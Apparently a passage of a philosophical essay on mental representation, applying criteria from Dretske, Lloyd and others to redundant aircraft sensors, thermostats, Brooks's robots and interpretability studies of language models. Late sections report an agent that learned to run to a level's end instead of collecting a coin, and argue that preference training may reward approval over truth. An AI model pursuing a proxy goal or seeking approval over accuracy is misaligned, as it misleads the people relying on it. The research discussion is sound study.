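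They would still have to decide whether the club has moral status, a question Petersen leaves open for clubs and nations. Its members care, and its goals come from theirs, so it seems to have the structure he asks for. But if Ann and Ben both find something they would rather do on Sundays and the club closes, it is hard to say who is worse off.

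## Machines with parallel sensors and controllers

Engineers give machines several sensors and controllers because parts fail. These machines make useful test cases, since a wiring diagram shows whether the channels meet, whereas it is hard to tell whether the sight and the smell of a snake produce one internal state in a kangaroo rat. The verdicts below apply the philosophers' criteria to machines they didn't discuss, except for voting devices, which Lloyd mentioned.

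### Three copies of one sensor

A thermostat can use three metal strips in a room and a circuit that switches off the furnace when at least two of their contacts open. No particular strip's contact has to be open for the circuit to do this, so the design meets the requirement of Dretske's argument from two routes. The design also fits Lloyd's theory, which allows a majority-rule device. A candle under one strip would no longer switch off the furnace, but a hot pipe in the wall behind all three still would.

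The Airbus A330 airliner similarly has three independent systems for measuring airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators. Each system has its own forward-facing tube, called a Pitot probe, which measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Each also has its own computer, which compares that pressure with the pressure of the surrounding air to work out the speed. A separate controller heats each probe.

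The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If ice blocks one probe and the speeds are 272, 271 and 97 knots, the median is 271, while the average would be 213. When one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree too much, there is no way to tell from the readings which one is wrong, so the computers reject both and switch the controls to a mode with fewer protections.

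If ice blocks two probes, the speeds might be 272, 97 and 97. The median is then 97, and the correct speed, 272, is the odd one out. The BEA studied thirteen cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and similar aircraft. In two, an autopilot came back into use while two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris met ice crystals at 35,000 feet, which probably blocked all three of its airspeed probes. The second airspeed reading began to fall about four seconds after 2:10 a.m., the first fell within the next second or so, and the third fell at seven seconds past. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed mode. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

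The ice alone didn't bring the aircraft down. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute, its pitch and altitude would have changed little without the pilot's inputs, and the aircraft in the thirteen other cases all stayed within their limits. But the accident shows that the speeds were "independent" only in a limited sense, because separate heaters and computers protected them against a broken heater or computer but not against weather that was too much for every probe.

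The measured speeds also affected the angle-of-attack channel, which seemed separate. Small vanes measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and the stall warning uses their readings. The vanes need enough airflow to work, so the computers ignore them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. During the long stall, the computers repeatedly treated the vanes' readings as invalid, so the warning kept stopping while the aircraft was still stalled.

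### One estimate from different kinds of sensor

Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together. The temperature of a room affects the infrared radiation from its walls and the speed of sound in its air, as well as the bend of a metal strip. Engineers often combine such signals with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman described in 1960. It maintains an estimate together with a variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and repeats two steps:

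1. **Predict.** The filter uses a model of the room to work out how the temperature should have changed since the last estimate. It increases the variance, because the model leaves out things like draughts.
2. **Correct.** The filter compares each new reading with the estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. It moves further when the estimate is uncertain and the sensor is precise.

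It closes a share of the gap equal to the estimate's variance divided by the sum of the estimate's variance and the sensor's. This is the inverse-variance rule for sight and touch, applied to one reading at a time. Suppose the last estimate was 18 degrees with a variance of 0.6. The heater has since run long enough to add 1 degree, and the model's uncertainty adds 0.4 to the variance.

| Step | Reading | Sensor's variance | Share of gap closed | Estimate | Estimate's variance |
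|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | | | | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct with metal strip | 21.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.50 |
| Correct with infrared | 19.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 19.7 | 0.25 |
| Correct with speed of sound | 19.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 19.6 | 0.19 |

The prediction also helps find faults. If a candle makes the strip read 30 degrees, the reading is 11 degrees above the prediction, while the typical gap is about 1.4 degrees (the square root of the sum of the two variances). A plain filter would still close half the gap and raise its estimate to 24.5 degrees, so engineers often add a rule that ignores any reading more than, say, three typical gaps from the prediction.

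This rule works even with a single sensor, as long as the fault is sudden. A strip that drifts by a tenth of a degree each hour can pass every test, because the predictions start from estimates that the strip has already biased. So the prediction isn't an independent channel. The other sensors reveal the drift, because the strip's readings then keep differing from the estimate in the same direction.

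The A330 also had a sudden-change rule, which changed the mode of its controls if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. Comparing the airspeed with data from a different kind of sensor might have revealed more. The aircraft calculated the wind from the difference between its airspeed and its ground speed, which came from inertial sensors that ice in the probes doesn't affect. In the BEA's example of icing, a blocked probe turns a 30-knot headwind into an apparent 249-knot tailwind. A filter that stored the earlier wind could reject that reading even if all three probes agreed.

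The filter's estimate satisfies Dretske's demand for several routes, since it continues if any one sensor fails. It fits Lloyd's theory less well than the vote does. Aizawa's strict reading of the multiple channel condition excludes it, because a filter can reach an estimate of 20 degrees from one sensor. This looks like a fault in the strict reading, since being able to work without two of its sensors hardly makes a filter a worse candidate for representing the room.

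### Two sensors, one in use

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. A function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushes the nose down when the angle is too high and the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains that two computers could run MCAS, and each took its angle from the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and the job alternated between them, so MCAS had only one sensor channel per flight.

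On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS used the left sensor on that flight and repeatedly pushed the nose down. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian committee's nine contributing factors, which include failures of documentation as well as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, so here too the sensor was only part of the explanation.

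Each sensor also contained two separate electrical devices that measured how far its vane had turned. One supplied the stall-warning computer, and the other supplied MCAS. The left-hand stall warning agreed with MCAS throughout only because both depended on the same vane. Aizawa's one-eared listener has the same problem, since the listener's many nerve cells all depend on one eardrum.

The aircraft recorded the 21-degree difference but didn't alert the pilots to it. Boeing had intended an alert to appear whenever the two angles differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. The alert would not have affected MCAS, and its procedure didn't tell pilots to do anything.

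A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators again attributed the loss of control to an erroneous angle from a single source. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely because a bird struck it. The Lion Air fault had a different origin, appearing after engineers replaced a sensor, but either fault was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree.

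### Is fault detection self-correction?

Adams and Maher require a representing system to change its own behaviour in response to its inaccuracies. The computers seem to do this when they vote to reject an iced-up probe, although they respond to disagreement, which is only evidence of inaccuracy. When two probes are blocked, the same rule rejects the correct speed. That needn't disqualify the machine, since people also go wrong when most of their evidence is misleading, and Adams and Maher don't require a system to correct every error.

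When the A330's computers rejected too many speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to the pilots. This resembles Nat telling somebody else to shut the window more than Nat shutting his own mouth. When only one reading is wrong, the vote prevents an error in the output rather than correcting one, because the median stays close to the true speed throughout.

The Kalman filter is a clearer case. Suppose it has no rule against outliers, and the candle pushes its estimate up to 24.5 degrees. The infrared and sound readings in the table would then pull it down to about 21.3 in the same cycle. The differences between a single internal state and later readings would have partly corrected an error in that state. If feedback that improves later behaviour is enough, a few lines of arithmetic meet the requirement. Adams and Maher could ask for more, but if they asked for a state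 that represents the mistake as a mistake, they would face the same threat of regress as they did with animals.

MCAS had no feedback of this kind. The pilots could stop it with switches that adjusted the tail, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again after five seconds. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted automatic nose-down adjustments. Boeing removed this feature for MCAS because MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up. So when the pilots pulled back, which was a sign that something was wrong, it no longer affected MCAS.

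### Thermostats that never meet

Suppose a room has three ordinary thermostats, each with its own bimetallic strip and heater, all set to 20 degrees. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outside, and each heater supplies 1,500 watts. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room needs 2,000 watts to stay at 20. If one thermostat breaks and its heater stays off, the other two can still supply 3,000 watts. If one heater sticks on, the others run less and the room stays at 20 degrees.

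Together, the three thermostats keep the room warm despite faults, so they have the persistence and plasticity that Nagel looked for in a goal-directed system. But no internal state combines their channels, and they influence one another only through the air. When one heater sticks on, the other two thermostats respond to the extra warmth exactly as they would to sunshine, and nothing registers a fault. This matters on a milder day. If it is 10 degrees outside, the stuck heater alone warms the room to 25, and the other two can only stay off.

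One could say that the three channels converge in the temperature of the room. But that is the condition the thermostats are supposed to track, so it can't also be their representation of it. An observer could record all three contacts and learn more about the room than from any one of them, but nothing in the room uses the combined pattern. So on any theory that requires convergence, the group pursues a goal without representing the room. If one strip can represent the room, as Millikan's approach would allow, there are three representations here and still no shared one. (There is also no central "warm enough" signal that somebody could fake.)

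Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots on a similar plan. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", he argued against designing a robot around a central model of the world. He also distrusted the usual division of intelligence into parts such as perception and planning, because he thought human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" to divide up correctly yet (quoted in Jordanous, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, 2020). Brooks divided his robots by activity instead. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid obstacles, a second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer linked sensing to movement, and higher layers could override lower ones.

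Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. A laser system found a can and drove the robot up to it, but sent no message to the arm that a can was there. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began extending the arm when they stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The can therefore affected Herbert through at least two channels, which, as with the thermostats, were connected only through the world outside the machine.

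Critics answer that such robots are full of representations. A number that comes from the sonar and steers the robot away from a wall seems to be about the distance to the wall. Anderson, who derives content from the function of guiding action, has reason to agree. Brooks expected this reply, and said that a number passing between two processes can be interpreted only by considering both, and that an extremist might call this implicit representation. His answer isn't decisive, because a nerve impulse also has to be interpreted through what produces it and what it does.

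The critics also face a problem, because if every state that responds to a particular input and affects the output is a representation, Brooks's claim is false by definition and no experiment with robots could bear on it. de Sousa described the range of opinion in 1991, from AI researchers who credited thermostats with simple beliefs to John Searle, who denied that any computer could really represent. Requiring convergence gives the dispute some content, because one can then say that Herbert may have had local states about distances or beams but had no state about the can that its laser and hand shared.

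Maja Matarić's Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, did have shared states. It followed walls and stored each landmark it encountered as a process in a network. A process became active when the sonar and compass readings together matched the stored landmark, and the network then helped choose a route. Toto had no central model of the kind Brooks opposed, so signals from different sensors can converge on a shared state without one.

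### Borrowed purposes

The philosopher Dale Jacquette objected that machines like Squint, which meet Lloyd's conditions, don't really misrepresent anything. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On Lloyd's theory, a machine represents an event because it could misrepresent it.
2. To call a state of the machine an error, we have to say what its object was supposed to be.
3. We work this out from the machine's conspicuous behaviour, by treating that behaviour as aimed at something.
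4. But the aim comes from a designer or an interpreter. Considered in itself, the machine has no aim, or none definite enough to settle the matter.
5. So the machine doesn't misrepresent anything by its own nature, and doesn't represent anything by its own nature either.

The A330's speeds illustrate the fourth step, though Jacquette didn't discuss them. When all three speeds drop sharply together in thin, cold air, that is a good sign of ice in the probes. If engineers had built the same circuits to detect ice, the low readings over the Atlantic would have been correct. Similarly, a misaligned sensor like the 737's may accurately report the angle of its own shaft and be wrong only about the air. Redundancy doesn't answer Jacquette's argument, because three channels into one state can serve to measure airspeed or to detect ice.

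One reply is that functions given by design are real. Engineers put the probes on the A330 to measure speed, and whether the probes did so on a particular night does not depend on how anyone interprets them now. This is enough for an accident investigator. Jacquette could accept it, though, because he denies only that the machine represents by its own nature. The reply also implies that redundancy adds little to representation, because if a designer's purpose can make three strips represent the room, it can make one strip represent it too.

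A more ambitious reply is that some machines get their functions from their own history. Suppose a computer generates a thousand random wirings for a heating controller, tests them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. After a hundred rounds, the surviving controller may have a state that exists because it helped earlier versions keep rooms warm, even though no engineer planned it or knows it is there. This process is much closer to the natural selection that shaped the toad.

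Jacquette could say that the purpose is still borrowed, because somebody chose to score the controllers on warmth. That choice does matter, since a score taken from the controller's own strip would favour warm strips as much as warm rooms. But people can choose what selection rewards without assigning a purpose to each state it produces. A pigeon fancier who breeds only from birds that come home also chooses the aim, and nobody concludes that the birds' sense of direction represents nothing.

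Some defenders of teleosemantics would add that biological functions are just as external, since on a historical account like Neander's they depend on an animal's ancestors. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of him. On a strictly historical theory, the duplicate's brain has no functions and its states have no content, at least at first. So if Jacquette requires a purpose that depends only on how a thing is now, neither toads nor thermostats meet the requirement.

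Jacquette could answer that a designed purpose is a problem because it comes from a mind, not because it comes from outside. Natural selection has no mind, so the toad's purposes aren't borrowed from anyone. This distinction seems reasonable, and it rules out the voting strips. It doesn't clearly rule out the selected controller, since a mind chose only the test. Either way, the objection succeeds against Lloyd's three conditions as he stated them, for much the same reason as Aizawa's dominoes do, but it is much weaker against a theory that adds a history of selection.

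### Which machine meets which criterion

The table omits these questions about purpose and covers only how the machines work. None of the machines can add a new kind of sensor by learning, so none meets Dretske's full requirement, and the content in each case could still be "a pattern of readings on these sensors". The filter meets only the first half of Sterelny's standard unless its estimate also has several uses, such as closing the blinds or sounding an alarm. Self-correction here means the weaker kind, feedback that reduces an error.

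| Machine | Several routes to one state (Dretske) | Lloyd's three conditions | Several kinds of cue (Sterelny) | Same output from varied stimulation (constancy) | Self-correction (Adams and Maher) | Still does its job if one sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical strips with a vote | yes | yes | no | no | only by outvoting one strip | yes |
| Three kinds of sensor with a Kalman filter | yes | on a loose reading | yes | yes | yes | yes |
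| Three separate thermostats | no | no | no | no | no | usually |
| MCAS in 2018 | no | no | no | no | no | not if it is the sensor in use |

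## Shared internal states in trained neural networks

An engineer can use a diagram to find the circuit where the A330's three airspeed readings meet. There is no comparable diagram for a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. People choose the model's general layout, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what each part responds to. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether several channels lead to one state inside the model, and whether that state affects what the model writes.

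### Reading a state and changing it

As the network processes a text, each layer in turn computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that takes the activations from one layer and predicts a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it predicts well on new sentences, the activations carry information about that property, much as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this connection to explain why probes matter to philosophers.

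But a probe reveals only a correlation. Because the probe isn't part of the network, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Someone could work out a car's speed from the rattle of its ashtray, even though the rattle doesn't affect how the car drives. A flexible probe may even learn to find the subject itself, using activations that only record which words occurred.

To test for use, experimenters change the activations and see whether the output changes. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, do this with pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Let b be the activations for the singular version, s those for the plural, and a a direction of length 1 that a training process searches for. They replace b with:

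b + ((s − b) · a) a

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If b is (3, 1), s is (−1, 2) and a is (1, 0), then s differs from b by −4 along a. Adding this difference to b gives (−1, 1), which has the plural's value along a and is otherwise the same as b. If the network now continues with "are" instead of "is", whatever varies along a affects its choice of verb.

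A state can be easy to read from a network's activations and still have no effect on the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examines features, components of the activations that a second network has learned to separate out, each active on only a small share of texts. At two late layers, a small set of features almost completely captured the direction that separates related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian (0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Yet changing these features never switched the output from one language to the other.

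### Three criteria, and what another channel adds

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds both kinds of test into an account of representation. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
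3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding imagines a network that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the network mistook "waltzes" for a verb. If the researcher is right, a probe should find parts of speech in the activations, and removing that information should make the network worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Changing the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun should also make the network more likely to accept the sentence about John.

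The third criterion is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its list of criteria and objects to defining representation relative to a single task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its purposes. But Aizawa's falling dominoes carry information that affects later dominoes, and they don't seem to represent anything, so information and use alone are probably not enough for representation.

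A state with one channel can meet all three criteria. Suppose a feature activates on the English word "small", helps the network produce its opposite, "large", and sometimes activates on "smell" by mistake. The feature might represent the word or the size. An experimenter can't use the criteria to tell which, because they have to choose a property before testing for it.

If the French "petit" and the Chinese "小" activate the same feature as the English "small", the English word is not present every time the feature is active. This is Dretske's argument from two routes, and it has the same gap, because the feature could still represent "small or petit or 小", which fits every case. The argument also requires the network to use the shared feature in each language.

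### The same features in several languages

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found that a feature shared across settings may have little effect. They searched Gemma 2, an openly available Google model, for features that become active when a prompt asks for a translation. They used four settings, which varied the languages of the instruction, the original text and the translation, and found 22 features that appeared in all four. They then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, while the model translated 862 new examples, and scored the results with an automatic measure of translation quality.

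Only one of the 22 shared features behaved like a switch for translation. Doubling it raised the scores in all four settings, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered them by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It had the same kind of effect in 23 settings, including some without any English. The other 21 features mostly had small or inconsistent effects. Gemma 3, a later model, also had 22 shared features, and again only one behaved like a switch.

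The remaining features still have a function. In Gemma 3, removing one of them lowered the scores by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the switch did. Doubling that same feature also lowered the scores, so the model evidently uses it for something other than starting a translation.

Boguraev and colleagues found more sharing when they studied grammar. Across four models and fifteen languages, they searched for a direction that controlled a grammatical choice in one language, then changed the activations along that direction in another. A direction from English that turns "is" into "are" might turn the Italian "è" into "sono". These changes worked significantly better across languages than in control tests, such as pairing the same contexts with unrelated, ungrammatical words. They worked less well between languages whose grammars differed more, so the languages' states may overlap to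 different degrees rather than being identical.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku performed a simpler task, giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation.

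The researchers also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". So the state for "small" can lead to different answers depending on the task, rather like Papineau's rat, which responds differently to the same bell depending on what it wants. One weakness is that swapping in "synonym" took six times the feature's normal strength.

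To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations, dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activates 60 features and its French translation 50, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found a shared space in the middle layers, even in models that were not trained mostly on English.

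The sharing of internal states across languages and scripts has limits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, English is still the default output in some respects. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of language-associated features. At least some of a network's states therefore depend on script as well as language.

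Pictures and words can also share an internal state. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Because either channel was enough to produce the state, as in Dretske's kangaroo rat, a false label could outweigh an ordinary view of an object. For example, a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

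### Separate networks that resemble each other

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different networks increasingly resemble one another internally as they grow and improve, even if one handles images and another text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the name comes from the idea that images and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, whose structure all the networks approach.

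One way to measure the resemblance uses a set of, say, 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, a researcher lists the ten other pictures nearest to it in an image network's activations and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language network's, then counts how many of those captions belong to the ten listed pictures. For two unrelated networks, the count would average about 0.1.

Such scores can rise without any real convergence. If two networks have 30 layers each and a researcher reports the best match among all 900 pairs of layers, luck alone will push the score up. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this and for the size of the networks by measuring how high the scores went on shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards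 greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement but survived for lists of neighbours. Larger models are more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between those items.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that even a strong resemblance between two networks would not solve the disjunction problem, because both might respond to badly lit horses as they do to dogs.

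The resemblance between the image network and the language network also isn't convergence in the sense that Dretske and Lloyd need, because the two networks, like the three separate thermostats, don't feed a common state. A common source could still explain why they are alike. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis this way, with one hidden space generating every kind of data, which resembles Ryder's appeal to the source of the correlations. But when people have written captions for the pictures, the resemblance may come partly from how people describe things.

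### Channels that pass through people

Suppose newspapers in ten languages report that a bridge has collapsed, all relying on the same mistaken agency report. A network trained on them has ten channels of text but only one independent source, much like the sensors that shared a fault.

The experiments on shared features don't test whether errors in different languages are independent. Lindsey and colleagues used translations that Claude had generated, and Nguyen and colleagues paired texts in other languages through the English sentences they had in common. This is a sensible way to test whether different wordings lead to the same state, but because the texts agree by design, it can't show whether the state would match the facts if the texts were wrong.

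*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests looking at cases where content and the statistics of the text favour different answers. For example, most writers in every language might repeat a legend that a certain lake is bottomless, while a few surveyors give its depth as 60 metres. A network that follows what people usually write would favour the legend, whereas one that tracks the lake's actual depth should give more weight to the surveys, because the surveyors measured it with a line. Adding another language in which people repeat the legend wouldn't help distinguish the two networks.

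Photographs depend less on description, since a camera records a dog whether or not anyone mentions it. But people choose what to photograph, and in CLIP's training the captions determined which words went with which pictures.

### Text, truth and approval

For Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, this dependence on people doesn't prevent a model's states from being about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a network that has only processed text could have states about dogs or uranium, and not merely states that people interpret that way. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

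1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training favoured the state for carrying it.
2. People write about the world, so states that a network forms from their texts can carry information about the world indirectly.
3. Developers train many models further on human preferences, including preferences for factually accurate answers.
4. This favours states that carry information about the world and so help produce true answers.
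5. So some states of these models are about the world.

In defence of the second step, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have told them, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of content. Wiring isn't sufficient either, because an untrained network that happened to have the same weights as a trained one would lack the right history, like Davidson's swamp duplicate. So redundancy has no special role in their account.

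They argue more cautiously that predicting text can be enough by itself in some limited domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations came to encode which squares were empty and whose discs were on the others. When experimenters edited the activations so that a disc belonged to the other player, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

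This is good evidence of use, and it shows a kind of constancy, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. But the list of moves determines the whole position, so the network would learn the same thing from transcripts generated without any discs or board. The network may represent a position in the game, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it represents a physical board.

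Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the argument from human preferences. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its own success or failure at catching flies shapes its detectors. A language model instead succeeds or fails by the judgement of human raters, and Cojocariu argues that its training connects it to the world indirectly, through them.

The distality problem makes this objection more precise. Raters sometimes approve of convincing falsehoods, so all rewarded answers are approved but only most are true. Neander would say that the toad responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms. Preference training seems to reverse this order, because giving true answers is a means of getting approval. The developers want approval to be a means of getting truth, but that purpose is theirs, which brings back Jacquette's worry about borrowed purposes.

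Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the states need not produce true answers every time, and that judges who rank answers by accuracy connect the reward to the facts. This seems right, but the connection would be stronger if developers also rewarded answers that passed other checks, such as running code or measuring the lake, because some rewards would then come without the judges' approval.

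*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could succeed just as well without any such connection to the world. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a model's words mean nothing because it lacks the intentions that give a speaker's words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models have minds or understand language. On their account, a model could have states about dogs even if its words meant nothing.

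In a more recent blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots trained on images, language, the position of the robot's own body and the results of its actions. If training favours an internal state because it helps the robot put a cup on a shelf, success depends on where the cup ends up, not only on what somebody writes about it. The channels also become more independent, since a mistaken caption and a slipping gripper need not have a common cause.

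### The coin and the end of the level

Training can also leave an agent's goal undetermined. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but during training they always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere afterwards, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

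During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour, so neither was rewarded more than the other. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and varied the coin's position differently.

| Coin's place in training | What the agent did when the coin was elsewhere |
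|---|---|
| Always at the right-hand end | Often ran to the end and missed the coin |
| Random in a share of the levels | Pursued the coin more often, the larger the share |
| Anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Found coins anywhere in the level |

The result in the last row is encouraging because fairly modest variation was enough to produce an agent that found coins in places where it had never encountered one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution. An agent learned with the coin always at the end of the level, then continued learning in levels where the coin had moved. It received no reward information in those levels, but it came to pursue the coin.

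Moving the coin tests what an agent's goal is, much as adding a second channel tests what Dretske's rat represents. But it can't show whether the goal is the coin or the picture of the coin on the screen, because the agent finds the coin only through that picture and the two always move together. To separate them, an experimenter could paint a coin that can't be collected on the background and see whether the agent learns to ignore it.

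### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent that can meet many different goals must contain a model of its environment. Here, a world model is a good estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes the state completely, has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other.

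The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", and choices between such sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then states that anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can work out an estimate P̂ whose error has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

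The proof is based on the choices an agent makes. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7. The agent has to commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times in 100 pushes. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. An observer can estimate the 0.7 by changing k and seeing where the choice switches, without looking inside the agent.

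If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit on the error for goals of up to 101 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times P. There is no useful guarantee for an agent that aims only at the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

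They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about success. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Brooks's work encouraged the hope that very general agents could do without a model of the world, and this result counts against that hope. It doesn't count against Herbert, since a robot that only collects cans isn't general in this sense. The result also doesn't meet Harding's requirement of use, because Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent's choices encode the model but that the agent may not plan with it.

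Whether the model must be about distal conditions depends on what the theorem's "states" are. If they are readings of a thermostat's strip, an agent that can produce any sequence of readings must contain a model of the readings. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state completely, so it doesn't cover cases where the room's temperature differs from what the strip indicates.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and may act at random. The environment can then include hidden conditions, such as the temperature in a corner with no sensor. But if the agent's goals concern only readings, two hidden worlds that always give the same readings require the same behaviour. Success depends on the hidden temperature if the goals concern the temperature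 itself, which raises the question of what made it the agent's goal.

Even an agent that observes both the room and the strip need not contain the relation between them. Richens and colleagues point out that when one condition affects another within the same time step, an agent can meet every goal by predicting how the two change together, whichever is the cause. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents must have a causal model, but it applies only to agents that can adapt when the environment changes. An agent could therefore control the temperature of an ordinary room perfectly without containing the information that a candle under the strip would leave the room cold.
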